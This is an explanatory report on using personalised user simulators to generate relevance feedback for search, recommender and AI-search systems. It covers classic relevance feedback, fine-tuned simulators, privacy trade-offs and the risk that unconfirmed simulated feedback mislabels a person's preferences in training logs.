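# Personalised user simulators as a source of relevance feedback, and the risks of training on it

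## What relevance feedback is, and why systems simulate it

Relevance feedback is any signal from a person about how well a search result, recommendation or answer meets their need, such as a label, a click, a choice between two options, an edit or a comment. Search engines have learned from such signals for decades, but people give fewer of them than developers want, so researchers have begun to produce them artificially. One way is to use a personalised user simulator ("simulator" for short), a model that receives one person's profile and past interactions and predicts what that person would do or how they would judge an output. Simulators are now usually large language models. In this report, human feedback is feedback that the person gave or explicitly confirmed, and simulated feedback is feedback from a simulator that the person has not confirmed. Developers can use either to update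 a search engine, recommender or assistant (the trained system), but an update based on simulated feedback will also reflect any mismatch between the simulator and the person.

### From marked documents to clicks

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search, introduced relevance feedback in the mid-1960s. *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback* (Salton and Buckley, 1990) starts from the observation that most people cannot write a good query without knowing what a collection contains, and so treats the first search as a trial run. The user marks the relevant results, and the system uses those marks to rewrite the query and search again.

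The classic rewriting rule is Rocchio's algorithm, which Gerard Salton's SMART system popularised around 1970. It treats the query and every document as a vector, a list of weights with one entry per term, and computes a new query:

q′ = α·q + β·mean(R) − γ·mean(N)

Here q is the original query, R is the set of documents that the user marked relevant, N is the set marked non-relevant, and mean() averages the vectors in a set term by term. The weights α, β and γ set how much the original query counts relative to the user's marks. Salton and Buckley illustrate the rule with two terms, "retrieval" and "information". A query for "retrieval of information" has the weights (0.7, 0.3), and the user marks a document on information science, with weights (0.2, 0.8), as relevant. With α and β both at one half and no negative part, the new query is (0.45, 0.55), halfway between the original query and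 the document. According to the standard textbook from Cambridge University Press (2008), positive marks are much more useful than negative ones, and many systems set γ to zero.

Salton and Buckley also noted that the benefit of feedback is easy to overestimate. A document the user has marked relevant will rise to the top of the second search because the new query resembles it, but this doesn't help a user who has already read it. They therefore compared the two searches only after removing every document the user had seen.

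Relevance feedback did well in the laboratory, but hardly anyone used it outside it. Salton and Buckley noted in 1990 that nobody had run it at scale in a working system, except in special-purpose applications. The web search engine Excite later offered it in full and then dropped it. According to the textbook's online edition at Stanford NLP, a 2000 study of Excite by Spink and colleagues found that only about 4% of query sessions used it. Most people wanted to finish a search in one go, and the feature was hard to explain. It mainly helped to find *all* the relevant documents, which web searchers seldom need.

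Search engines learned from behaviour instead. Aliannejadi, Gwizdka and Zamani, in *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems*, credit the progress of commercial web search to large-scale implicit feedback from clicks, skipped results, cursor movements and dwell time (how long someone stays on a page). A click is weaker evidence than a label, since people also click on results that disappoint them, but it takes no extra effort from the user, and search engines can collect millions of them. The commercial value of this data came up in the United States' antitrust case against Google. In September 2025 the court ordered Google to share some of it, including which links users click and how long they hover over them, with qualified competitors. The court called the data "raw material", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies,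 Rejects Structural Relief*.

### Feedback with no user in it

*Relevance Feedback*, a set of lecture slides from Oregon Health & Science University, lists blind feedback as another source besides explicit marks and observed behaviour. In blind feedback, more commonly called pseudo-relevance feedback, the system has no evidence from the user about which results are relevant. It runs the query, assumes that its top results are relevant, updates the query as though a user had marked them, and searches again.

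Pseudo relevance feedback mostly helps, but it has a well-known failure called query drift. In an example from Cambridge University Press' *Pseudo relevance feedback* (2008), someone searches for copper mines and the top several documents are all about mines in Chile. The system then adds Chilean vocabulary to the query, and the second search returns documents about Chile. *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (Otero and Parapar, 2026) calls this topic drift and defines it as the point at which the expanded query no longer represents what the user meant.

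Feedback that no human supplied can improve search results, but how much blind feedback helps depends on the search engine. *A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs* (Jedidi, 2026) tested it on 13 collections, scoring each ranking from 0 to 100 by how many relevant documents appeared in the first 20 places and how high they stood. Blind feedback raised the average score of a keyword search engine from 36.5 to 38.7, although the score fell on four collections. A simple form of blind feedback lowered the average from 30.4 to 26.1 for a dense retriever, which compares texts by learned numerical representations of their meaning. When a language model read the top ten results and only those it rated highest were used in the update, the average reached 43.3 for keyword search and 35.5 for the dense retriever. Keyword search reached 44.5 when the feedback consisted of eight imaginary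 answer passages written by the language model, with no real documents.

Otero and Parapar's experiment shows that such a judge gives better feedback when it has more information about the particular need. They too had a language model discard documents it judged irrelevant before the update. On a collection of news articles, the ranking score (average precision, which runs from 0 to 1) rose from 0.2004 with blind feedback to 0.2137. When they also gave the model the narrative, the paragraph that tells human assessors what should count as relevant for that topic, the score rose to 0.2390, and far fewer queries came out worse than before. Keeping only the truly relevant documents would have given 0.2747. This is a reason to expect some benefit from personalisation, but an indirect one, because the narrative states the need outright, whereas a simulator has to infer it from what a person did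 on other occasions.

Query drift is also a mild form of a larger problem. It spoils only one search, because the next one starts from a fresh query. Training a model on bad feedback can spoil later searches too, because the change stays in the model.

### Why AI search receives less feedback

AI search engines answer in prose, so they lose much of the feedback on individual documents that older search engines collected. They split a question into sub-queries, retrieve passages for each, and have a language model write a single answer. *NExT-Search* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this with traditional search, in which a click or a skip referred to one document and could therefore train the ranking directly. An AI search engine typically gets a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a short comment on the finished answer.

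Their example is the request "Plan a trip to attend SIGIR 2025", where SIGIR is an academic conference on information retrieval. The first answer places the conference at the University of Padua on 15–19 July, but it should have been the Padova Congress Center on 13–17 July. If the user gives that answer a thumbs-down, the retrieval stage may have fetched an outdated page, or the language model may have misread a good one. The user may also have missed the wrong dates and disliked the hotels. Developers can't distinguish these cases from one rating of the whole answer, so they can't tell which part to fix. Silence is also ambiguous. Aliannejadi, Gwizdka and Zamani point out that a user who leaves without comment may have found the answer or given up on it.

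Dai and colleagues propose two remedies. One, *User Debug Mode*, lets the user open each stage and correct it. In the conference example, the user deletes a sub-query about sightseeing, adds one about registration fees, and moves the one about dates ahead of the one about flights. The user then removes an earlier conference's proceedings from the retrieved documents and ranks the organisers' own site above a news article. Finally, the user corrects the dates in the answer and asks for cheaper hotels. Each edit produces a before-and-after pair for one known stage, which developers can use to train that stage.

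Few people will go to this trouble, judging by the history of Excite. Dai and colleagues expect this too, and propose a marketplace where users could sell their corrected searches to others. For everyone else they propose *Shadow User Mode*, in which a personalised agent learns a profile from the user's past behaviour and supplies the corrections for them, stage by stage. At first the agent only suggests corrections and the user confirms them. A confirmed suggestion still counts as human feedback, though the person has merely approved what a model drafted. Dai and colleagues expect that users will hand over more of the work over time and the agent will increasingly replace them, at which point the feedback is simulated. In their perspective paper, which has no experiments, they make a good case that stage-level feedback is missing, but they leave the question of whether an agent can supply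 it accurately to later work.

One of their example profiles is a user who consistently puts convenience ahead of cost when booking hotels. Real records are seldom that consistent. An invented traveller with 50 past bookings, each a choice between a hotel near the venue and a cheaper one farther away, might have taken the near hotel 35 times and the cheaper one 15 times. "Prefers to stay near the venue" is a fair summary of this record, but it is wrong about 30% of the bookings.

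### Language models, policies and rewards

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next word is. It writes by picking a word, adding it to the text and repeating. The text that someone supplies is the prompt, which steers the output without changing the model. Fine-tuning changes the model by continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which adjusts the internal numbers that determine its predictions. To simulate the traveller, a developer can therefore put the 50 bookings into a prompt or fine-tune a model on them.

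A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. For a hotel assistant, the situation is the traveller's request and the conversation so far, and the actions are its possible replies. A reward is a number that expresses how good an action was. Reinforcement learning samples actions from the policy, gives each one a reward, and makes the well-rewarded actions more probable.

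Training needs far more rewards than people can give by hand. Developers therefore commonly collect a limited number of human judgements, often choices between two answers, and train a second model to predict them. This reward model then scores new answers in place of people. A simulator can also provide these scores. Its approval is then a proxy reward, the score that training raises in place of the person's real satisfaction.

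*User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) defines user simulation as building an agent that can reproduce every action a specific user may take while attempting a specific task on a specific system. The simulator also has a policy, which at each step computes the most plausible next action from the task, the user's traits, the state of the system and the interaction so far.

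### What sets a personalised simulator apart

A simulator can play an acting role or a judging role. In the acting role it produces the user's next move, such as typing a query, answering the assistant's question, or clicking on a hotel. In the judging role it scores what the system produced, for instance by rating a list of hotels or choosing the better of two lists. The same model may do both, but the skills differ, so a simulator could write messages that sound exactly like the traveller and still pick the wrong hotel.

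Several other tools do one of these jobs without modelling any particular person. Suppose an assistant has drafted two replies to the traveller, one recommending the nearer hotel and the other the cheaper one.

A generic judge is a language model that scores outputs for an average user. Its input is the request and the two replies, with no information about the user, so it would give the same verdict for any traveller. Jedidi, and separately Otero and Parapar, used generic judges to filter documents.

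A role-played user follows an invented persona, such as "a thrifty academic who dislikes taxis". It has definite tastes and can hold a lively conversation, which makes it useful for trying out an assistant. But the academic doesn't exist, so nobody can check the simulated choices against real ones. At most, a researcher can compare a large set of personas with a real population.

A reward model fitted to pooled raters learns from the real choices of many people at once. If most raters preferred the cheaper hotel, the model will tend to score it higher for everyone, including a traveller who chose the nearer one 35 times out of 50. Balog and Zhai describe such a reward model as essentially a user simulator, which it is in their broad sense, but the user it simulates is an aggregate of the raters.

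A personalised simulator uses the 50 bookings, or a profile drawn from them, to predict this one traveller's choice. Researchers can test it by holding back some of the bookings and checking how well it predicts them. Its individual fidelity is how closely it matches that traveller, while population fidelity is how closely a simulator matches the distribution or average over many people. A model may do well on one and badly on the other.

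### The case for simulation

Interaction data is scarce and slow to collect, and Balog and Zhai point out that even the logs of a major search engine cover only part of what people need and prefer. Data on a single person is scarcer still. The traveller has made 50 bookings in all, while a reinforcement-learning run may call for judgements on many thousands of candidate replies, more than anyone would sit through. A simulator can judge them at any time and needs only computing power to do so.

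Balog and Zhai also compare simulation with other ways of running experiments. Fixed test collections are cheap and repeatable, but they do not react to what a system does. User studies capture people's reactions, but they are expensive and rarely give the same result twice, because participants tire and learn as they go. Live tests on a running service reach many users, but the experimenter cannot control who those users are or replay a session with one thing changed. A simulated user can repeat the same task with every version of a system, and if its settings are explicit, the experimenter can change one of them, such as patience, and keep the rest fixed.

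Simulation also avoids testing half-trained systems on real users, who would get poor results and might be put off the service. *A Survey of Large Language Model Empowered Agents for Recommendation and Search* (Zhang, Qiao et al., 2025) gives the same two reasons, cost and damage to the user's experience, for having agents built on language models provide feedback in place of real users. Protecting users matters most in reinforcement learning, because a policy that learns by trial and error will try many bad actions.

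Privacy is a weaker argument for simulating a particular person than for simulating users in general. Balog and Zhai observe that interaction logs contain sensitive information, which keeps them out of reach of researchers outside the company that holds them, and that synthetic data could take their place. But a personalised simulator needs one person's history, which is the sensitive information itself. Dai and colleagues name the balance between personalisation and privacy as an open problem of their own proposal.

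Balog and Zhai acknowledge that simulators built on language models have weaknesses. Language models pick up the biases of their training text and over-represent some groups' opinions, and a biased simulator passes its bias on to any system that learns from it. They also tend to reason in an idealised way, without the fatigue and limited memory of real people. Balog and Zhai still argue that a simulator need not be perfect to be useful. They point to search evaluation, where the relevance labels in almost all test collections are incomplete, yet this tends to have little effect on which of two search engines scores higher. The analogy is reasonable for comparing finished systems, but it applies less well to training, where the system keeps changing to raise its score, even where the score is wrong.

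## Building a simulator from one user's history

To build a personalised simulator, a developer collects one person's history, condenses it into a form a model can read, and has the model predict that person's choices. Most simulators use the same model for every user and change only the history it reads.

### What the history contains

The invented traveller's records on a booking site might include 50 bookings, a few hundred clicks, star ratings for some hotels, past searches, a written review that complains about street noise, and a ticked box for "breakfast included". Bookings are good evidence because the traveller paid for them, but there are only 50. Clicks are more plentiful but much noisier. The review is the only record that contains a reason. The ticked box is a declared preference, which the traveller may abandon when a cheaper room turns up.

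Developers usually simplify the user's records. In *LLM-Powered User Simulator for Recommender System*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) converted ratings of 3 stars or more to "like" and lower ratings to "dislike", which removed the difference between a lukewarm 3 and an enthusiastic 5.

A choice is also hard to interpret without the alternatives. Booking a nearby hotel means little if every other hotel was full, yet most public datasets record only what the user picked. Of the eight datasets that Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) used in *Mirroring Users*, only the news dataset included the lists that users saw. For the other seven, they mixed the real choice with 2 to 12 other items, drawn partly at random, partly from items that similar users had chosen, and partly from items with similar content.

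### Condensing the history

The simplest method is to put the raw decisions into the prompt as examples. For the traveller, that means 50 entries, each listing the two hotels, their prices and distances, and which one the traveller booked. This keeps every detail, including the exceptions, but the model has to process all of it for every prediction. More history does not always help. In *PACIFIC* (2026), raising the number of preferences in the prompt from 5 to 25 slightly lowered a language model's accuracy, from 61.75% to 59.5%.

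A written profile is shorter than the history it summarises. *KVUse* (2026), a method for running language-model recommenders more cheaply, includes a typical prompt for producing one. The model receives the current profile and the user's latest items, and must write one paragraph of 150 to 300 words that begins "This user". It rewrites the paragraph as new activity arrives, so the profile stays about the same length as the history grows. How the history is presented to the model also matters. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) tested summaries of viewing history against the topics that hundreds of users had clicked, and settled on giving the model only video titles, in groups of similar videos.

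A summary can lose the exceptions, such as the traveller's 15 cheaper bookings. One remedy is to test the profile against real choices while writing it. *iAgent* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a model the current profile and two items, one the user chose and one picked at random, and asks it to guess which one the user chose. The model then sees the right answer, with the user's review if there is one, and revises the profile. The agent uses the profile to reorder a recommender's list on the user's behalf, which requires the same kind of prediction as simulating the user. On Amazon book data, it put the right book first out of ten in 35.1% of cases, against 31.9% for a version that lacked both the revised profile and a further step that picks out what is relevant to the current request.

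A third method keeps the full history in a searchable memory and retrieves a few relevant pieces for each new case. For a conference trip, the simulator would look up the traveller's earlier conference trips rather than their beach holidays. *VIBE-Bench* (2026), a test of personalised language models, includes one version of this method that searches by shared words and another that searches by similarity of meaning. In either version, the simulator cannot use records that the search misses. Old records can also be irrelevant, so in *IntPro* (2026) a model decides for each situation whether to consult the history at all.

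Many simulators combine these methods. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user has a first-person profile, a memory of recent choices and a longer-term memory. The model revises the profile at intervals. Revising it after every choice would take more computation and would let a single odd choice change it.

### The output: P(a | M, L)

Wei and colleagues define a simulator's output as a probability, P(aᵢ | M, L), for each item the user could choose. M is the user's memory, meaning the profile and history in whatever form the simulator stores them. L is the list of items l₁ to lₖ that the system shows, and aᵢ is the action of choosing item lᵢ. The probabilities for a list add up to 1.

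Suppose the list contains a hotel next to the venue, a cheaper one a bus ride away, and a hostel. The simulator might give them probabilities of 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05. A simulator that always chose the hotel next to the venue would match most of this traveller's bookings but miss the times they choose the cheaper hotel. A developer can get these probabilities by labelling the options A, B and C and reading how likely the model is to produce each letter as its next word. The developer can also run the model many times and count its answers.

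This definition has no action for closing the page. Wei and colleagues list this as a limitation and explain that public data on such cases is lacking. So if all three hotels are bad, the probabilities still add up to 1, and a system that learns from the simulator's choice gets a positive signal for one of them. A company with complete logs could add "none of these" as an action.

### Prompting a general model

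The easiest simulator to build is a general language model with the user's profile in its prompt and no further training. *On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023; presented at SIGIR 2024) describes the usual reference point, Agent4Rec, which uses GPT-3.5 to simulate 1,000 users, each with three modules.

The profile module starts with 25 items picked at random from a real user's history, which ChatGPT summarises into a description of their tastes. It also includes three traits computed from the data: how many items the user rates, how far their ratings differ from the average, and how many genres those items span. The memory module records what the simulated user has seen and done, along with its supposed satisfaction and fatigue. The action module lets the simulated user watch and rate films, move to the next page, leave, and answer questions about the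 experience afterwards.

To test the profiles, the researchers gave each simulated user 20 items and had it pick out those the real user had interacted with. On film data, accuracy was 69% when half of the items were real choices and 62% when one in ten were. In the second case, a simulator that rejected everything would have scored 90%. Precision, the share of picked items that were real choices, fell from 69% to 21%. The researchers attribute this to the model's tendency to pick a fairly constant number of items however many suit the user. A system that learned from these picks would receive mostly false approval whenever good items were scarce.

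This kind of simulator has become more common. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo et al., 2026), a survey of research on recommenders built around language-model agents, found that the share of papers using agents as simulators rose from 13.3% in 2024 to 24.7% in 2025.

Prompting takes little work to set up but more computation to run, because the model reads the profile again for every judgement. *PRISM-X* (2026) measured the difference in personalised assistants rather than simulators. Prompting with a description of the user took 38 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as using fine-tuned models, one of which stored each user's preferences as a small set of learned numbers. People also preferred the fine-tuned models' answers.

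### Fine-tuning on logged behaviour

Fine-tuning can make a small model a better simulator than a much larger one that only has a prompt. Wei and colleagues built UserMirrorer, which turns recommendation logs into training data. The logs cover news, shopping, short videos, music, books, films, mobile apps and games. UserMirrorer first converts each logged choice into a scene, a text that contains the user's memory and the list of options.

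Logs record what people chose but not why, and some clicks are accidents. UserMirrorer therefore gives each scene a rationale, a short account of how the user might have reached a decision. The format comes from a 1978 model of consumer behaviour. Each rationale describes what prompted the user to act, which item features matter, and how the user weighs them, from gut feeling to careful comparison. A weak model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a stronger one with 32 billion each write ten rationales per scene.

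The next step selects scenes that are hard for the weak model but manageable with help. The weak model reads each rationale and predicts the user's choice, and the method measures how unsure that prediction is by its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of item i. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of one item and highest when all items are equally likely. For each scene, the method takes the average entropy after the weak model's rationales and subtracts the average after the strong model's. A large difference means better reasoning makes the choice much clearer, so the weak model can learn from that scene.

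The last filter compares the predictions with the user's actual choice. If none of the rationales leads to that choice, the method discards the scene as noise. Otherwise it pairs a rationale that led to the right item with one that led to a wrong item. The small model first trains on the good rationales alone, then on the pairs, using direct preference optimisation to learn to prefer the good rationale in each pair. About 10,000 examples were enough, and larger sets of up to 40,000 added little.

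The small model's accuracy on lists of five items rose from 22.7%, barely above the 20% expected from random guessing, to 55.0%. The 32-billion-parameter model that had supplied the better rationales reached 39.7%, and Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best commercial model in the comparison, reached 47.7%. Most of the small model's gain came from fine-tuning on real choices. Fine-tuning on randomly selected scenes gave 48.3% without rationales and 53.9% with them, so the rationales added 5.6 points. The elaborate selection method added only 1.1 more.

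Simulated clicks from the fine-tuned model also helped train recommenders. On film data, one recommender placed 6.1% of users' held-out choices in its top five, up from 5.2%. On game data, another recommender started at 5.2% on the same measure. Clicks from the model before fine-tuning lowered this to 4.6%, while clicks from the fine-tuned model raised it to 5.6%.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the gains were much smaller on the news data, the only set with real lists. Accuracy there rose from 19.9% to 34.0%, slightly below Gemini 3.0 Pro's 34.8%. News may be harder to predict, but the larger gains on the other sets may also come partly from the model learning how artificial lists differ from real choices. For instance, a film someone chose is usually better known than one drawn at random. Second, the noise filter cannot distinguish an accidental click from a real choice that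 was out of character. If no rationale explains why the traveller took the cheaper hotel one spring, the filter removes that booking from the training data, and the simulator learns a more consistent traveller than the real one.

### Fine-tuning on the user's side of real chats

For conversations, the equivalent of a click log is a collection of real chats. Developers often instruct an assistant to play the user, but assistants have learned to be helpful, clear and thorough, and users often aren't. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, UserLM, to write the user's messages. They took 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o summarise in one line what each user wanted. UserLM learned to produce each user message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to recognise when the user would stop. The 8-billion-parameter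 version took 227 hours to train on four graphics processors.

UserLM resembled real users far more closely than prompted assistants did. A detector of AI-written text rated its messages 80% likely to be human on average, against 90% for real messages and 3% for GPT-4o playing a user. At predicting when a real user would end the conversation, UserLM scored 63.5 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 1.4. A stronger assistant was not a better simulator, as GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini on only two of six tests. The choice of simulator also affected the assistant's measured performance. When GPT-4o helped simulated users with coding and maths problems, it scored 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM.

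UserLM, however, simulates people in general and has no information about any one of them. Naous and colleagues propose it as a base that others could fine-tune into personalised simulators with less data than training from scratch would need. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aimed to simulate specific individuals. Their model reads some of a person's earlier messages and a summary of their stable traits, and writes that person's next message. During training, a language-model judge compares the generated message with the real one and scores how hard it is to tell which the person wrote.

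Naous and colleagues tested the simulator on users whose data they had not used in training. Human readers mistook its chat message for the real one in 57% of cases, where 50% would mean that readers could not tell the two apart. On Reddit comments the figure was 50%. GPT-5 and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, using only prompts, did little better than the 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers started from, because their messages sounded like an assistant's. These results cover only how well the simulator imitates a user, and the researchers leave training user models as judges to later work.

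### Combining a language model with a statistical one

Recommenders have long used statistical models that learn from many users' histories which item tends to follow which. These models are fast, but they give no reasons. Zhang, Liu and colleagues combined one with a language model's account of what people like and dislike. The language model reads each item's description and reviews once, in advance, and lists keywords for its good and bad points, such as "child-friendly" or "loud". When the recommender suggests a restaurant, three predictors vote:

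- A keyword matcher checks whether the restaurant shares more good points with places the user liked, or more bad points with places the user disliked. If the counts are equal, it picks at random.
- A similarity model makes the same comparison by meaning, so that "noisy" can match "loud".
- The statistical model predicts the user's reaction from the sequence of past visits.

The simulated user likes the restaurant if at least two of the three predict a like. Because the language model runs beforehand, a prediction took 0.76 seconds, against 2.42 for a simulator that calls a language model every time and 0.53 for a purely statistical one. The combination was also slightly more accurate than the other two, with an AUC (the chance of ranking a liked item above a disliked one) of 0.674, against 0.643 and 0.658.

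The statistical model is meant as a fallback for unfamiliar kinds of item, but one of the researchers' own examples shows that it can offer little protection. A user who had visited only restaurants received a suggestion for a bakery. The similarity model predicted a dislike and the statistical model a like. The keyword matcher found no matches, so it picked at random and chose "like". That random choice decided the outcome, which would have counted as the user's approval in training.

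### Users with little history

Without any history, M is empty and P(a | M, L) reduces to P(a | L), so the simulator makes the same predictions for every new user shown the same list. With a little history, it should rely partly on what other people choose. Suppose that 40% of travellers choose the near hotel, and that a developer gives this figure the weight of ten bookings. If a new traveller has made three bookings, all near the venue, the estimate is (4 + 3) / (10 + 3), or 54%. For the traveller with 35 near bookings out of 50, it is (4 + 35) / (10 + 50), or 65%. A statistical model can apply this formula explicitly, but a language model that reads three bookings in a prompt has no such rule and may either ignore them or treat them as a firm preference.

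Demographic data is another fallback. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation*, predicted clicks on an advertisement for a jelly product without any click history. They described five audience segments to GPT-5 nano by age, gender, parenthood, income and a general interest in shopping, and had it decide repeatedly whether such a person would click. Its daily predictions for each segment were off by 26% on average, and the absolute error was about half that of the best method without a language model. Adding an invented personality and occupation made the predictions worse.

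Much of this information was about groups. The prompt also stated that younger adults ignore banner advertisements more than older adults do, and the two oldest segments did click most in this campaign. Everyone in a segment got the same prediction, which is useful for planning a campaign but of little use for personalisation. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with identical demographics held sharply different opinions. The result also rests on one week of one campaign, the same campaign on which Choi and colleagues compared their prompts.

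Even a fair amount of a user's history may help less than one would hope. In *PRISM-X*, fine-tuning an assistant on each person's own ratings worked only slightly better than fine-tuning it on everyone's ratings together. People's preferences in ordinary conversation may be mostly alike, or a few ratings per person may be too few to show the differences. In either case, a simulator that scores well on average may mainly reflect what most people want.

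### The privacy cost of the profile

A detailed profile makes the simulator more specific to the user, but also makes a leak more harmful. Removing names only partly protects the user. Agent4Rec leaves out name, age, gender and occupation, but a list of 25 rated films may still single someone out.

Alternatively, the history can stay on the user's own device. *IntPro* cites a method that trains a model on many users and then adapts it to one person on that person's device. The fine-tuned UserMirrorer models have only 3 billion parameters, so running a simulator locally is plausible. Federated learning also lets many devices improve a shared model. Each device trains on its own data and sends only its changes to the model to a server, which averages them. The raw history stays on the device, although the changes can still reveal something about it.

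Another option is to share the history in a coarser form. Maeda, Asai and colleagues (2026) compared three levels of detail in *Puda*. Eight people browsed the web as 20 invented characters, making 50 to 110 page visits per character. A travel-planning assistant then received either the detailed history, keywords from it, or categories from a fixed list, always with basic account details such as age and address. A fixed list is safer because it cannot contain an unexpected name or place, although a health category could still be revealing. A language model scored the travel plans from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the character's preferences, how fresh the suggestions were, and how sound the reasons were.

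| What the travel assistant received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 2.28 |
| Account details only | 3.30 |
| Account details and categories from a list of 26 | 3.73 |
| Account details and categories from a list of 256 | 3.96 |
| Account details and categories from a list of 810 | 4.20 |
| Account details and keywords (best version) | 4.27 |
| Account details and detailed browsing history | 4.32 |

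Maeda and colleagues emphasise that the finest categories achieved 97.2% of the detailed history's score. That percentage overstates how well the categories did, because a plan made with no information about the user already scored 2.28. Compared with account details alone, the detailed history added 1.02 points and the finest categories added 0.90, or 88% as much, which is still a good result for a much less intrusive record.

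The language model that did the scoring is a weaker point. In a smaller test against eight human raters, its scores had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.53 with their average, depending on the criterion. It was also given the character's full browsing history whichever version the assistant had received, which could favour plans that drew on those details. The task was to suggest destinations, for which broad interests are a good guide. Predicting which of two hotels a person will book may need the detail that the categories remove.

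Puda also sent some of the user's data to the cloud. A small local model wrote the page summaries and keywords, but GPT-5 nano, a cloud model, received the detailed history to produce the categories. Maeda and colleagues expect small models to take over this step as they improve.

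## What feedback the simulator gives, and at which stage

A simulator can give feedback in several forms, each of which provides different information for training. For example, after an assistant recommends hotels to the traveller, the simulator could grade each hotel, predict which ones the traveller would click, choose between two answers, rewrite part of an answer, or write a complaint about it.

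### Grades, clicks, choices, edits and critiques

A relevance grade is a label for one item, such as 3 out of 4 for the hotel next to the venue. Grades can show that every result was poor, but they don't record why, so a noisy hotel and a distant one may both get a 1. Simulators also use grades during a search. Kruff, Breuer and Schaer (2025), in *Evaluating Contrastive Feedback for Effective User Simulations*, had a language model play a journalist who searches news archives and labels each article relevant or irrelevant. The simulated journalist searched more effectively when the prompt included summaries of the articles already judged than when it had only the topic description. By the same mechanism, one wrong label could make later queries worse.

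A click shows that an item looked better than its neighbours, not that it was good. The simulated searchers in *Generative Agents Navigating Digital Libraries* (2026) write queries, click and decide when to stop, and each one is set up from a real user's sessions. The paper reports that over 90% of the clicked documents fitted the user's profile. But the profile was part of the simulator's input, so this mostly shows that the simulator followed the profile.

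An AI assistant may give users nothing to click on. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku, 2026) describes a design assistant that retrieves 40 invitation templates and builds on one of them, so the user never sees the other 39. A simulator could still predict clicks on all 40, but nobody could check those predictions against real clicks.

Having the simulator choose between two answers avoids the need to interpret a score of 3, but the choice doesn't show how much better the preferred answer is, or whether that answer is good. Some human evaluations also allow a verdict of "same". Without that option, the simulator has to pick a winner even when the traveller would have no preference.

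An edit supplies the corrected version. In *In-Place Feedback* (2025), 15 researchers corrected model-written summaries of their own papers and rated direct editing above written comments on all five questions, most clearly on fatigue. Simulators don't tire, so for them the benefit of editing is precision. But an edit doesn't give the reason for the change. If the simulator deletes a hotel from an answer, the trained system can't tell whether the hotel was too far away, too expensive, or closed.

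A written critique gives the reason for a user's judgement. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that models made a larger share of substantive, rather than stylistic, changes when they revised with real users' critiques than without them. A developer must still turn the critique into a number or an example before training on it. Some simulators therefore return a verdict as well as written feedback. The prompt in *AgentHabit* (2026) asks whether the person could use the result for its purpose, then for a reaction in that person's own style.

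### The conference trip, stage by stage

Dai and colleagues outline a personalised agent for Shadow User Mode. At each stage of an AI search, its prompt contains the user's profile, the query, the stage's current output and a list of permitted changes. The agent must explain what it would change and produce a revised version. They give only prompt templates for the agent, and a human makes all the edits in their conference example. The invented traveller's profile might record that they usually stay near the venue, dislike street noise and want breakfast included.

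The search engine first splits "Plan a trip to attend SIGIR 2025" into questions about flights, the date and place, nearby hotels, and sightseeing. The simulator could narrow the hotel question to quiet hotels with breakfast. The human deleted the sightseeing question, but the simulator has little basis for doing so, because hotel bookings do not show how the traveller spends a free evening. It could move the question about dates ahead of the one about flights, but any sensible planner would do that without knowing the traveller.

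Similarly, when judging retrieved documents, the simulator needs only general competence to put the organisers' site above a news article and to discard an earlier conference's proceedings. The traveller's profile becomes useful when the simulator ranks hotel pages, because it could move up pages that give walking distances or mention quiet rooms.

The draft answer has the wrong dates and venue. The template for this stage contains the profile, the query and the draft, but not the retrieved documents, so the simulator would have nothing to check the dates against. It might even make the answer worse by looking for hotels near the wrong venue. The human user in the example also asked for cheaper hotels, and the revised answer added one at €90 a night, ten minutes' walk from the venue. A simulator whose profile puts convenience first would have had no reason to ask for a cheaper hotel, although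 this traveller chose the cheaper one 15 times out of 50.

A personalised simulator helps only where the right correction depends on the person. Elsewhere, a generic judge with access to the documents would do better. Personal suggestions can also lead a search away from its question. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) introduces MyScholarQA, a tool that infers a researcher's interests from chosen papers and proposes ways to tailor a literature report. In automated tests with four models, 16% to 28% of the personalised proposals contradicted the user's query, against 7% to 11% of generic ones. When 21 researchers used the tool, the most common faults in the proposals they disliked were being too narrow (43.8%) and drifting off topic (23.6%).

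In NExT-Search, a change at one stage makes every later stage run again. A poor edit to a sub-query would therefore also change the documents and the answer.

### Confirmed suggestions and unconfirmed logs

The researchers using MyScholarQA could edit or reject each proposal before the tool wrote its report. Dai and colleagues also begin with an agent that asks for confirmation, but later in the paper they add feedback generated by the agent to the logs that periodically retrain each stage, alongside explicit user corrections. They describe this simulated feedback as abundant but potentially noisy, and leave open how to combine it with human feedback.

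Suppose the simulator removes the €90 hotel from the traveller's answer. If the traveller sees this suggested edit and rejects it, the log gains a human correction exactly where the profile is wrong. If nobody asks the traveller, the log falsely records the traveller as having rejected a cheap hotel.

When people confirm feedback, they can only approve or reject what the simulator suggests, and their approval partly reflects what they believe the tool can do. One of Balepur and colleagues' participants skipped the complex proposals until the tool seemed to handle the basics.

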